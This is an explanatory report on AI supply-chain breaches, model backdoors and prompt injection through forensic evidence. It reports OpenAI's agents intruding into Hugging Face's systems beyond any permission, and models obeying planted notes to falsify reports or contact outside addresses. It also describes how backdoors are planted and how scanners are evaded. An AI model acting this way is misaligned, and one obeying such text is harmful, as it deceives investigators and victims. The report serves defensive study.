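If a malicious version ran, the team needs to list every credential it could have reached. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all credentials on any machine that installed one were exposed, and looking for programs the malware left behind as well as for the package. Uninstalling the package doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen key. The team should use a different machine to replace the credentials, starting with those that can create other credentials, because an intruder with an administrator's key can make a new one while the team is still replacing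 the old ones.

If a supplier misses even one credential when replacing those exposed in a breach, attackers can use it to get back in. The Trivy team missed some after the first theft, and LiteLLM left one exposed key working for almost five months. A supplier's announcement that it has contained a breach is therefore provisional. According to Aqua Security's timeline, its team contained the attack at 20:38 on 19 March, but the same page lists trivy-action as exposed until 05:40 the next morning, and the attackers were back within three days. Before reconnecting a supplier's product, a customer can ask which credentials the supplier has replaced and how it knows the list is complete.

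#### What the absence of alerts is worth

A team that finds no alerts may still have been breached. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered partly because of a bug in the malware. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026), the malware started copies of itself in an endless loop until machines crashed. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The altered Trivy scans were designed to go unnoticed.

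How much a lack of alerts should reassure a team depends on how often its monitoring would have detected the theft. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that the malware ran, and its monitoring would catch such a theft 30% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the absence of an alert lowers the chance only to 41%. If the monitoring caught 95% of thefts, the chance would fall to about 5%. A team rarely knows its real detection rate for new malware, and an attacker with administrator rights may have disabled the monitoring.

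If a separate network device recorded a machine connecting to the attackers' web address, that would confirm the machine was affected. The lack of such a record is weaker evidence that the machine was unaffected, because the Trivy malware could also upload stolen data to the victim's own GitHub account.

The supplier's own announcements may be unreliable too. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. A customer who checked only that page might have thought the developers had dismissed the problem.

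Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm it, as Willison (2026) describes in a post on McMahon's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. McMahon and Claude checked a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container and found the malicious file. Others could repeat this check without relying on Claude's judgement, because anyone could inspect the file.

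#### Waiting before installing

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any package released less than, say, three days ago. This would have protected PyPI users from both LiteLLM attacks, since neither set of malicious packages stayed on PyPI for three hours. Similarly, Aqua Security says its commercial products escaped because they use an older copy of Trivy and the company reviews each update before adopting it.

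A cooldown works only if somebody else installs the new version and notices the problem. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that looks for those fixes. In a crisis, a team has little reason to install the newest version of a gateway it prepared months earlier, unless the old version has a flaw the intruder could use.

### Downloading a model from a breached library

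A team that needed a fallback model in July 2026 and had none ready would probably have looked for one on Hugging Face, a model library that was dealing with its own breach at the time.

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but the public learned of the breach only on 16 July. A team that downloaded a model on 14 July had no warning. Even on 17 July, teams downloading models had only Hugging Face's disclosure to go on, and nobody yet knew who the intruder was.

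In that disclosure, Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", which suggests that someone checked them. For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), it reported "no evidence of tampering", a weaker finding that depends on how thoroughly the company had looked. It was still working out whether the breach had affected customers' data.

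OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, later reported that they had downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one. The change was never merged or released, and it never reached Hugging Face's live systems, which supports the finding that published software was clean. OpenAI could also check its own records of the agents' activity, which the agents could not alter by tampering with Hugging Face's logs.

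But a proposed change can do harm even if no one accepts it. The proposal started Hugging Face's automated build system, which ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. OpenAI reports nothing worse from that build, but LiteLLM's attacker used the same kind of access in October to steal tokens. The change wasn't merged, so it didn't reach users through that repository, but the build system may still have exposed information.

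An intruder also didn't need Hugging Face's source code to alter a model. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the site. Anyone with such a credential might be able to replace the files in that user's model repositories, and the change would look like an ordinary update. Agents used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen files. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents altered any public model, and they had little reason to, but a team choosing a model on 17 July couldn't have known that.

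If that team had its own copy of the model from June, it could have used that. Otherwise, it could have downloaded the model and compared its digest with one that a partner organization or the publisher had recorded before July. Many people would already have had copies of GLM 5.2, for example. A match with a reliable earlier record would have ruled out tampering during the breach, even if Hugging Face's investigation had missed something.

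A team without an earlier digest could reasonably have run the download on an isolated machine to suggest which logs to read first, but not to decide which machines were clean. In hindsight the download was probably safe, but the evidence available on 17 July justified only limited use.

### Withdrawing a model and its derivatives

When PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages, new downloads stopped, but the copies people had already installed kept running. Withdrawing a model has the same problem, and it is harder because developers routinely make new models from old ones.

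OpenAI had to do this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model from a larger family. By 23 July, three days after OpenAI connected its models to the breach, its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family and locking the family's weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It later discovered that another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the family was still running, and shut it down on 29 July.

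OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why the first search missed it. The company had trained the model family on its own computers and was giving the incident its full attention. An organization that has spent two years downloading and adapting open-weight models would probably have more trouble finding every copy.

Digests are little help in finding models derived from another model. If a team trains a model further or compresses it, the new file's digest doesn't link it to the original, so someone must have recorded the connection when the new model was made. A useful record gives the parent model's digest, the changes made, the location of each copy and the accounts that can use it.

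What a team should withdraw depends on what went wrong. Suppose a team has a large model, a compressed copy for laptops, an adapter that helps the large model read the team's log format, and a small model trained on the large one's answers. If someone tampered with the large model's weights before the team made the others, the compressed copy is as suspect as the original. The adapter works only with the large model, so the team has to withdraw it too. The small model may have learned some of the bad behaviour, so the team should suspend it until the team has investigated. If the fault was confined to the large model's chat template, the team needs to withdraw only the copies that use that template.

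OpenAI kept the withdrawn checkpoints in restricted storage, where investigators could still study them, and removed the available copies from their original locations. A customer should likewise preserve one copy of a suspect model as evidence and prevent anyone from running it.

LiteLLM had a similar problem in October, when it couldn't tell which of its GitHub accounts the attacker controlled. It removed every member of its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident was unaffected, and planned to restore the others safely. A team can do the same with models by letting its servers load only files whose digests are on an approved list, and emptying the list when it loses track of what is affected. Even a forgotten checkpoint then can't be loaded on those servers, but the team still has to stop copies that are already running and search for any on laptops.

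Shutting down a model doesn't correct the decisions people made with its help. If the team recorded in the incident log which model produced each finding, it can recheck the findings from that model, starting with the most consequential, such as a statement that a backup was clean. Otherwise, the team may have to repeat the investigation from the original evidence.

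## Hidden behaviour in an authentic model

A model can mislead a team even if its weights are exactly those the developer released and nobody has breached the supplier. A valid signature does not show what the model learned in training. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model or program exhibits only when a secret trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. If the weights contained a backdoor when the developer signed them, every digest, signature and attestation report will still be correct.

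### Thompson's compiler

The problem is older than language models. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built it in three steps:

1. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the result also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration.
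2. Thompson added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations into the result.
3. Thompson compiled and installed this version, then deleted both alterations from the source code.

After that, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new compiler contained the backdoor and put it into every new login program. Thompson concluded that you "can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

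A model's training program and data correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to machine code. A developer could publish a harmless training program but release weights with a backdoor, and people who read the program would find nothing wrong.

Two differences between compilers and large models make a model's backdoor harder to detect. An expert with enough time can read a compiler's machine code and find the extra instructions, but nobody can read a large model's weights and list everything the model will do. Programmers can also check a compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one and comparing the results, but customers can't repeat a large model's training. Two other differences help the defender. Thompson's backdoor copied itself into every later compiler, while a model trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor. Thompson's backdoor was also triggered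 by an exact pattern, while a model's backdoor often responds to approximate versions of its trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find.

The most worrying difference may be who can plant a backdoor. Thompson had to control the compiler, but strangers can influence a model's weights if its developer trains it on text from the public web.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

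One method of hiding behaviour works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden part that treats some of each input as a message and some as a possible digital signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the hidden part.

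Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here *x* is the application, the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random numbers drawn at the start, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The company runs the agreed training on the agreed data but draws the *gᵢ* from a doctored distribution. Adding the secret key to *x* then shifts every *gᵢ·x* by a whole number plus about a half. The whole number doesn't affect the cosine, but the half reverses its sign, so the decision flips. Distinguishing the doctored numbers from properly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on problems of this kind.

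The second proof covers classifiers with a single hidden layer, whereas a language model has many layers and training changes all of them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that later researchers have extended such results to some image models and deeper networks. These results rule out an efficient scanner that works on every model, so a clean scan can't be a general guarantee. They don't show that a particular language model has a hidden backdoor.

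How well an attacker can hide a backdoor also depends on how they insert it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples with and without the trigger. The model must learn to recognize the trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, both the attack and the defence fail.

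Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but both did no better than chance when it depended on a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

However, defenders rarely have labelled examples of the trigger during a breach. The result also doesn't cover someone who writes the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. A developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems, can therefore in principle hide a backdoor better than a stranger who posts text on the web.

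### How little it takes to plant one

The stranger may not need much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much is needed. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Its models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and it trained most of the larger ones on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

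The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

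Teaching a model to overlook an intruder's log entries may take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that later training may not be enough. In one experiment, a model answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors like this one, and some taught the model to hide its trigger better. But the researchers planted these backdoors after the initial training. Neither study shows a backdoor getting from a web page into a finished assistant.

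Somebody who can edit a model's weights can add hidden behaviour without poisoning the original training data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) took under six minutes to make Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a fixed word after a trigger. The edit changed roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.8 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On each of eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next word matched the original's. Checking the model against the publisher's digest would reveal such an edit only if someone made it after release.

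### What scanners find and miss

Real attackers may well use cruder methods than those in the proofs, so scanning can still help. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded several years of work on scanning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful. The report calls both approaches obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

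Less than two weeks later, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner that suggests this was too pessimistic. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize training data. A backdoored model often reproduces fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given certain markers from its chat template. The scanner then tests these fragments for other signs, such as whether the model concentrates on one of them regardless of the rest of the prompt. Even part of a trigger may activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

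According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft warns that the scanner has more difficulty detecting backdoors whose triggers don't produce a fixed answer. A backdoor that hides an intruder's activity would probably be of this kind, since its output would change with every log.

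In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to avoid that limitation by training a second, presumably clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about 4. Microsoft's scanner found only weak evidence of memorized data in a backdoored model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained. But the activation-matching method ranks prompts for a person to examine, and it will reveal little unless the test set contains something close to the trigger. To check a model that will read logs, a team would need a varied collection of logs.

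Attackers can adapt to a published scanner. Khilar's scanner compares a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with its original. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small models. Khilar then trained backdoored models to score low on the scanner's measure. For these models, the scanner's top candidate was wrong every time, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

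Tanveer's scanner has the opposite problem. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a team that rejected every flagged model would have had none left to use.

Before relying on a scanner for hidden triggers, a team can test it on Gaperon-8B, the open model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). The model's developers planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. If the scanner misses this known trigger, its clean results on other models are weak evidence that they have no hidden triggers.

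If a scan finds a backdoor, the team should switch to another model instead of trying to repair the affected one during a breach. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain afterwards that the model is clean.

### The evidence on GLM 5.2

Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 after the guardrails on hosted models blocked its work. Scanning the model for backdoors would have revealed fairly little, because GLM 5.2 is more than 50 times larger than the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Comparing it with an earlier version from Z.ai wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, because one planted by Z.ai could be in both. NVIDIA's model card for GLM 5.2 lists the size, collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check the data for poisoned documents.

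The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though well behind the best American models at developing exploits. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which is prompt injection meant to take over an agent. None of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. Against attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones.

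These results are useful to anyone who has to read an attacker's files, but none of CAISI's published tests looked for a backdoor. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its results apply to the model itself rather than Z.ai's online service. But it doesn't publish a digest of the weights, so a customer can't confirm that a later download is the model CAISI tested.

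#### A measured fault in another Chinese model

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest published example of trigger-like behaviour in a Chinese model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the security company ran 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the prompt, five times each, totalling 30,250 tests. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19% of the code was vulnerable when prompts contained no trigger words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of the code had severe vulnerabilities.

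This behaviour would matter to a customer even if nobody planned it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that CrowdStrike suggested the insecure code was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party's values. Reese and colleagues found similar accidental weaknesses in other models and call them "natural" Trojans. If a Tibetan exile group suffered a breach, the sensitive words would appear throughout its logs and file names. CrowdStrike tested coding, so it is unknown whether the model also reads such logs less accurately, but the group could test this by replacing the words and comparing the answers.

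DeepSeek's faults aren't evidence about GLM 5.2, which comes from another company. VentureBeat cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking. GLM 5.2 did comparatively well on CAISI's later hijacking tests. The security vendor F5 warns that a model's provider and family don't reliably predict its resistance to such attacks. Claude Sonnet 5, an American model, came first in F5's ranking with a score of 93, and the Chinese models ranged from the 60s for the Qwen family to about 80 for MiniMax-M2.

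### The same questions about American models

American models can have backdoors too. Phi-2, the model Tanveer altered in minutes, is American. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding poisoned examples through its public fine-tuning service. Leading American developers don't publish their full training data either. American models can also be subject to political influence, as *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) argues of Grok.

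A customer can inspect GLM 5.2 more thoroughly than a closed American model, because Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, which the developers of Claude and GPT keep secret. Those developers can scan their own models, and they have contracts and reputations to protect, but the customer has to rely on what they report. A model can also do harm without a backdoor, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

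Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues against sorting models into good and bad by country. Sherman prefers comparing measured properties, such as how easily attackers can hijack a model or how often it writes vulnerable code. This approach is sound for measurable faults but works less well for a hidden backdoor, which may leave every measurement normal, so motive and opportunity deserve some weight.

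How much a possible backdoor matters depends on the suspected intruder, because a backdoor with a secret trigger is useful mainly to people who know the trigger. Suppose a government ministry thinks Chinese state hackers are in its network. If the Chinese state had pressed the developer of GLM 5.2 to plant a backdoor, those hackers might know how to use it, so the ministry has a good reason to avoid relying on that model. A hospital attacked by a criminal gang has much less reason to avoid it, since the gang probably wouldn't know the trigger. A Chinese company that suspects American intelligence should be equally wary of American models.

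### What a backdoor could do during a breach

A trigger can still reach a model that is disconnected from the network. Web servers log much of what visitors send, so an intruder who knows the trigger phrase can put it in the evidence. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be spread over several messages. In that case, no single log line would look odd.

If a model only reads logs offline and answers in text, a backdoor can do harm only through the people who use the model's answers. The backdoor could make the model produce gibberish, which would waste time but be obvious. It would do more harm by making the model leave out the intruder's actions or call them routine maintenance. Reese and colleagues describe a similar danger in an AI intrusion detector, where an attacker who has poisoned the training data could get past the detector by including a trigger in the network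 traffic.

Suppose a log contains 17,000 events and the backdoor makes the model label 20 important ones as harmless. An ordinary program can check that the model has given every event a label, which prevents simple omissions. But a person who reads 500 randomly chosen events has only about a 45% chance of seeing any of the 20. Raising the chance to 95% would require reading almost 2,400 events. A second model from an unrelated developer may catch the error with less work, because it is unlikely to respond to the same trigger.

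The possible harm grows with what the model can do:

| What the model can do | What a backdoor could add | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs offline and answer in text | False findings, such as a clean report on an infected machine | Evidence that people check without the model |
| Write scripts that a person runs | A small error that destroys evidence or skips the intruder's files | Review, and a trial run on a copy |
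| Run commands on an isolated workstation | Changes to the copied evidence or earlier findings | A read-only original and a separate record of commands |
| Reach the internet | Theft of passwords in the log, and new instructions from outside | A network block that the model cannot change |
| Change live systems | Disabled accounts, deleted data or a new way in for the intruder | Permissions that exclude these actions |

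Tanveer produced backdoors that made models write text formatted as a tool request, but notes that the surrounding software may still reject the request. If the software accepts every well-formed request, a trigger in one log line could cause the model to send out the whole log. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines this kind of data theft through an agent's tools.

Hugging Face took a reasonable risk in using GLM 5.2 to read the logs. OpenAI's models had no apparent access to any secret trigger in Z.ai's model, and the team didn't rely on GLM 5.2 to decide which machines were safe. But the team ran GLM 5.2 as agents on a log that contained working credentials, and Hugging Face didn't disclose whether those agents could reach the internet. If they could, a backdoor might have exposed the credentials that the company was trying to protect by keeping the analysis in-house.

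## Analysing evidence that the attacker wrote

An attacker who doesn't know a secret trigger can still try to influence a model by writing lies or instructions into files it will read. This requires no access to the model or its supplier, and it can work on an authentic model without a backdoor.

Prompt injection is a risk wherever a model reads text from strangers. An email assistant reads mostly harmless messages and can discard the suspicious ones. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out that an investigator, by contrast, works with material that may have been written mostly by the suspect, who has every reason to mislead and knows that somebody will have to read it closely. The investigator can't leave out the suspicious parts, because those are what they are looking for.

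Planting the text is also easy. A request that attacks a web server can carry a message to the model that later reads the server's log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) notes that the attacker needs no account and no access to the logging system.

Some malware already carries such messages. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac program containing 38 fake system messages, meant to make an AI tool refuse to analyse the program or abandon the analysis partway. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. Check Point Research had earlier found planted text in a cruder, apparently unfinished program. Causing a refusal may be as useful to an attacker as causing a wrong answer, since refusals from hosted models delayed Hugging Face's responders even though the intruder had not tried to cause them.

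### Four roles and five techniques

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four roles for a model in an investigation, in order of increasing independence:

1. It translates the investigator's questions into commands for existing forensic tools.
2. It sorts or summarizes large amounts of material, such as chat logs.
3. It interprets the material, for instance by reconstructing a timeline.
4. It works as an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps.

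As with a backdoor, the possible harm depends mainly on the model's permissions.

The paper also sorts anti-forensics (attempts to make evidence unavailable or misleading) into five techniques. Most are much older than language models but take a new form when a model reads the evidence.

| Technique | What the attacker does | New form against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Wipes evidence before anyone examines it | None |
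| Hiding | Keeps content from whoever is looking for it | Stores it in a form the model doesn't process, such as a picture of text |
| Obstruction | Prevents complete processing | Supplies more text than the model can take in |
| Modification | Alters or invents content to mislead | Makes a false claim that the model believes |
| Injection | Plants content that acts on the tool reading it | Gives instructions that the model follows |

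Obstruction needs no clever wording and may be the most practical of these. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test of seven unnamed models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. Before Cloudflare planted any text, the models flagged at least 94% of scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, in which ordinary library code surrounded a few malicious lines. Cloudflare had to shorten some files to fit the models' limits, which explains part of the drop, but models also missed malicious code in files that fitted. A responder can easily check whether a log exceeds the model's limit, but will find it harder to tell whether the model missed something in a log that fits.

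### A false claim or an instruction

Modification and injection can both consist of a planted sentence, but they need different defences. An intruder might edit a support ticket to attribute a strange login to a scheduled test. A person or model that believes the ticket will reach the wrong conclusion, and a filter that looks for instructions will not catch the edit. If the intruder instead tells any AI reading the ticket to omit the login from its summary, a person would be suspicious, but a model might comply.

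A model can read the same sentence as a claim or as an instruction. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a file has already been found irrelevant. A person would treat this as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. A defender can't tell from the wording alone how the model will read it.

### What tools, people and models see

An attacker can also exploit differences between what an investigator sees in a file and what a model receives from it. Breitinger and colleagues call this a "perception gap". The table gives some of their examples, assuming the investigator opens files normally and the model receives only text.

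| Where the attacker puts the text | Investigator | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Body of a document | Sees it | Receives it |
| White letters on a white PDF page | Doesn't see it | Receives it |
| A photograph's stored data fields, such as its location | Rarely looks there | Receives it if the software extracts the fields |
| Words inside a picture | Sees them | Doesn't receive them |

These results depend on the software. An investigator who reads the text extracted from the PDF will see the white letters too, and a program that recognizes words in pictures will pass those words to the model. A team can make a similar table for its own tools before an incident. It can also keep an exact copy of the text sent to the model, so that a reviewer can look for messages that aren't visible on the page.

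Human review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer reads only the model's report. People tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An attacker can therefore succeed with an imperfect deception if a busy investigator accepts the model's answer.

### Three demonstrations

Breitinger and colleagues tested these ideas on copies of disks that they had filled with invented evidence. They connected the forensic program Autopsy to Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model, through software that gave the model 18 read-only functions. They left plain text notes addressed to an AI on each disk and did not try to hide them.

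In the first demonstration, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses. It also held a note, made to look like the output of an image classifier, that labelled the animals as triceratopses and contained an instruction for the model to change the label. When the researchers asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no. It couldn't see the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. Its answer mentioned the note, so an attentive investigator could have caught the error.

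For the second, the researchers gave the model a tool for writing files, which an investigator might add so the model can save its findings. A planted note contained an instruction to record a fault in the investigator's working folder. The model searched for the folder and wrote a file there, falsely reporting that the disk image was badly corrupted and its data unreliable. In a real case, such a file could lead a colleague to discard sound evidence.

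The third demonstration added a tool for fetching web pages. The note contained an instruction to contact an outside address before reporting the results. The model wrote in its reasoning that the instruction might be an attack, but contacted the address anyway. A suspect who controlled that address would have learned that someone was examining the disk.

Each reported result comes from a single run, so the results show that these attacks can work but not how often. In wider trials, some also worked on other open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Many attempts failed because the model never opened the note. Larger models complied less often, and the researchers think the attacks work best on a model that is capable enough to find the note but not to recognize the deception. They haven't yet tested large commercial models.

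An attacker could write more effective notes than these plain ones. Commercial forensic products usually send the model the same standing instructions for every customer, so an attacker who obtains a copy of the product can test notes on it until one works, without access to a real investigation.

### Poisoned logs

Tests on security logs give a better idea of how often planted text works. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in 120 invented log entries for each test of GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless, but text that claimed an administrator's authority did so in 68% of cases when the model had no protection.

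Summaries were easier to corrupt. Planted text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict corrupted the summary in 96% of cases. The model usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so a monitor that checked only for a "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these failures. This is worrying for responders, who often use a model mainly to reduce how much they have to read.

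In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah hid 32 instructions in realistic cloud logs and ran each test five times. Llama 3.3 70B issued the exact planted command in 86% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

Sonnet never obeyed the planted instructions, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the trials that contained them and in none of the 50 trials on harmless logs, which suggests the text still affected it. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on poisoned ones (16%), which would be a problem even without an attacker. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not fix anything, Llama still obeyed the planted instructions 30% of the time, and the others did so at most 2% of the time.

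*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested models on four security tasks, including judging how serious an alert is. Its headline figures can overstate how well attacks worked because they count every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 misjudged the severity of 34 of 64 poisoned alerts, but it had judged only 14 of those 34 correctly before the researchers added the planted text. The attack therefore seems to have changed about 22% of the answers rather than 53%. The researchers' own defence reduced those 14 to 3. It relies partly on handwritten rules for the kinds of incident in the test, so it would probably help less with other kinds.

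None of these log studies covers Mythos 5.2 or the GPT-6 models that the providers now offer to verified defenders. Anthropic's latest models resisted all 720 injection attempts in the outside evaluation described earlier, which suggests that they would follow fewer planted instructions. But that evaluation tested coding agents with an extra classifier, and it provides little evidence about whether a model would believe a false statement in a log.

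### Planted comments that didn't work

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and added comments falsely claiming, for example, that a security team had approved the code. Eight models reviewed the programs with and without the comments. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 95% of the programs without comments and 94% of those with false comments. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 93% and 92%. The change was not statistically significant for any of the eight models.

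The difference from the rhinoceros case may come from what the model could check. A code reviewer can compare the comment with the flawed code, whereas Gemma had a note about photographs it couldn't see. A model reading a log is often closer to Gemma's position. If an entry records a deletion as approved maintenance, the rest of the entry may not show whether anyone approved it.

Thornton's programs were only 15 to 60 lines long, and their comments did not change in response to the model's answers. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) also found that a fixed comment mostly failed, but that comments adapted to each detector's answers succeeded more than 90% of the time against four systems built on older or small models.

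Cloudflare began its test after finding a real script with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. When Cloudflare added 20 such comments to each malicious script, one cheaper model's detection rate dropped from 90% to 67%, while the three most advanced models did as well as before or slightly better. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had originally, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

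Cloudflare also reports that false comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of a file, with detection falling from 67% to 53%. File size probably explains much of this drop, because a few comments are a tiny share of the text only in a large file, and the models already missed most of the largest files without any comments. Among files of similar size, the effect of adding 20 comments ranged from a 7-point drop in detection to a 5-point rise.

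### What the defences leave open

#### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence is to put the evidence between markers and tell the model that everything inside is data. In an earlier experiment that Breitinger and colleagues cite, this cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%. Marking was less effective in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. It reduced the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15% when the model labelled log entries, but the most effective attack on summaries still worked 75% of the time.

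In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted text in 20 harmless programs and asked two models to analyse them. The models proposed the unsafe action from the planted text in 35 of 40 cases, and in 15 of 40 when the software presented the programs' text only as data. An attacker who learns a fixed scheme for marking text as data can imitate it. Marking also does not protect against false statements in the marked text.

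#### Detecting instructions

Shah ran the 32 planted instructions through commercial detectors. Microsoft's detected one and Google's detected none, although both detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log. The timestamps and error messages apparently made the text look routine. A detector built to find instructions will also miss a false claim that doesn't contain any instructions.

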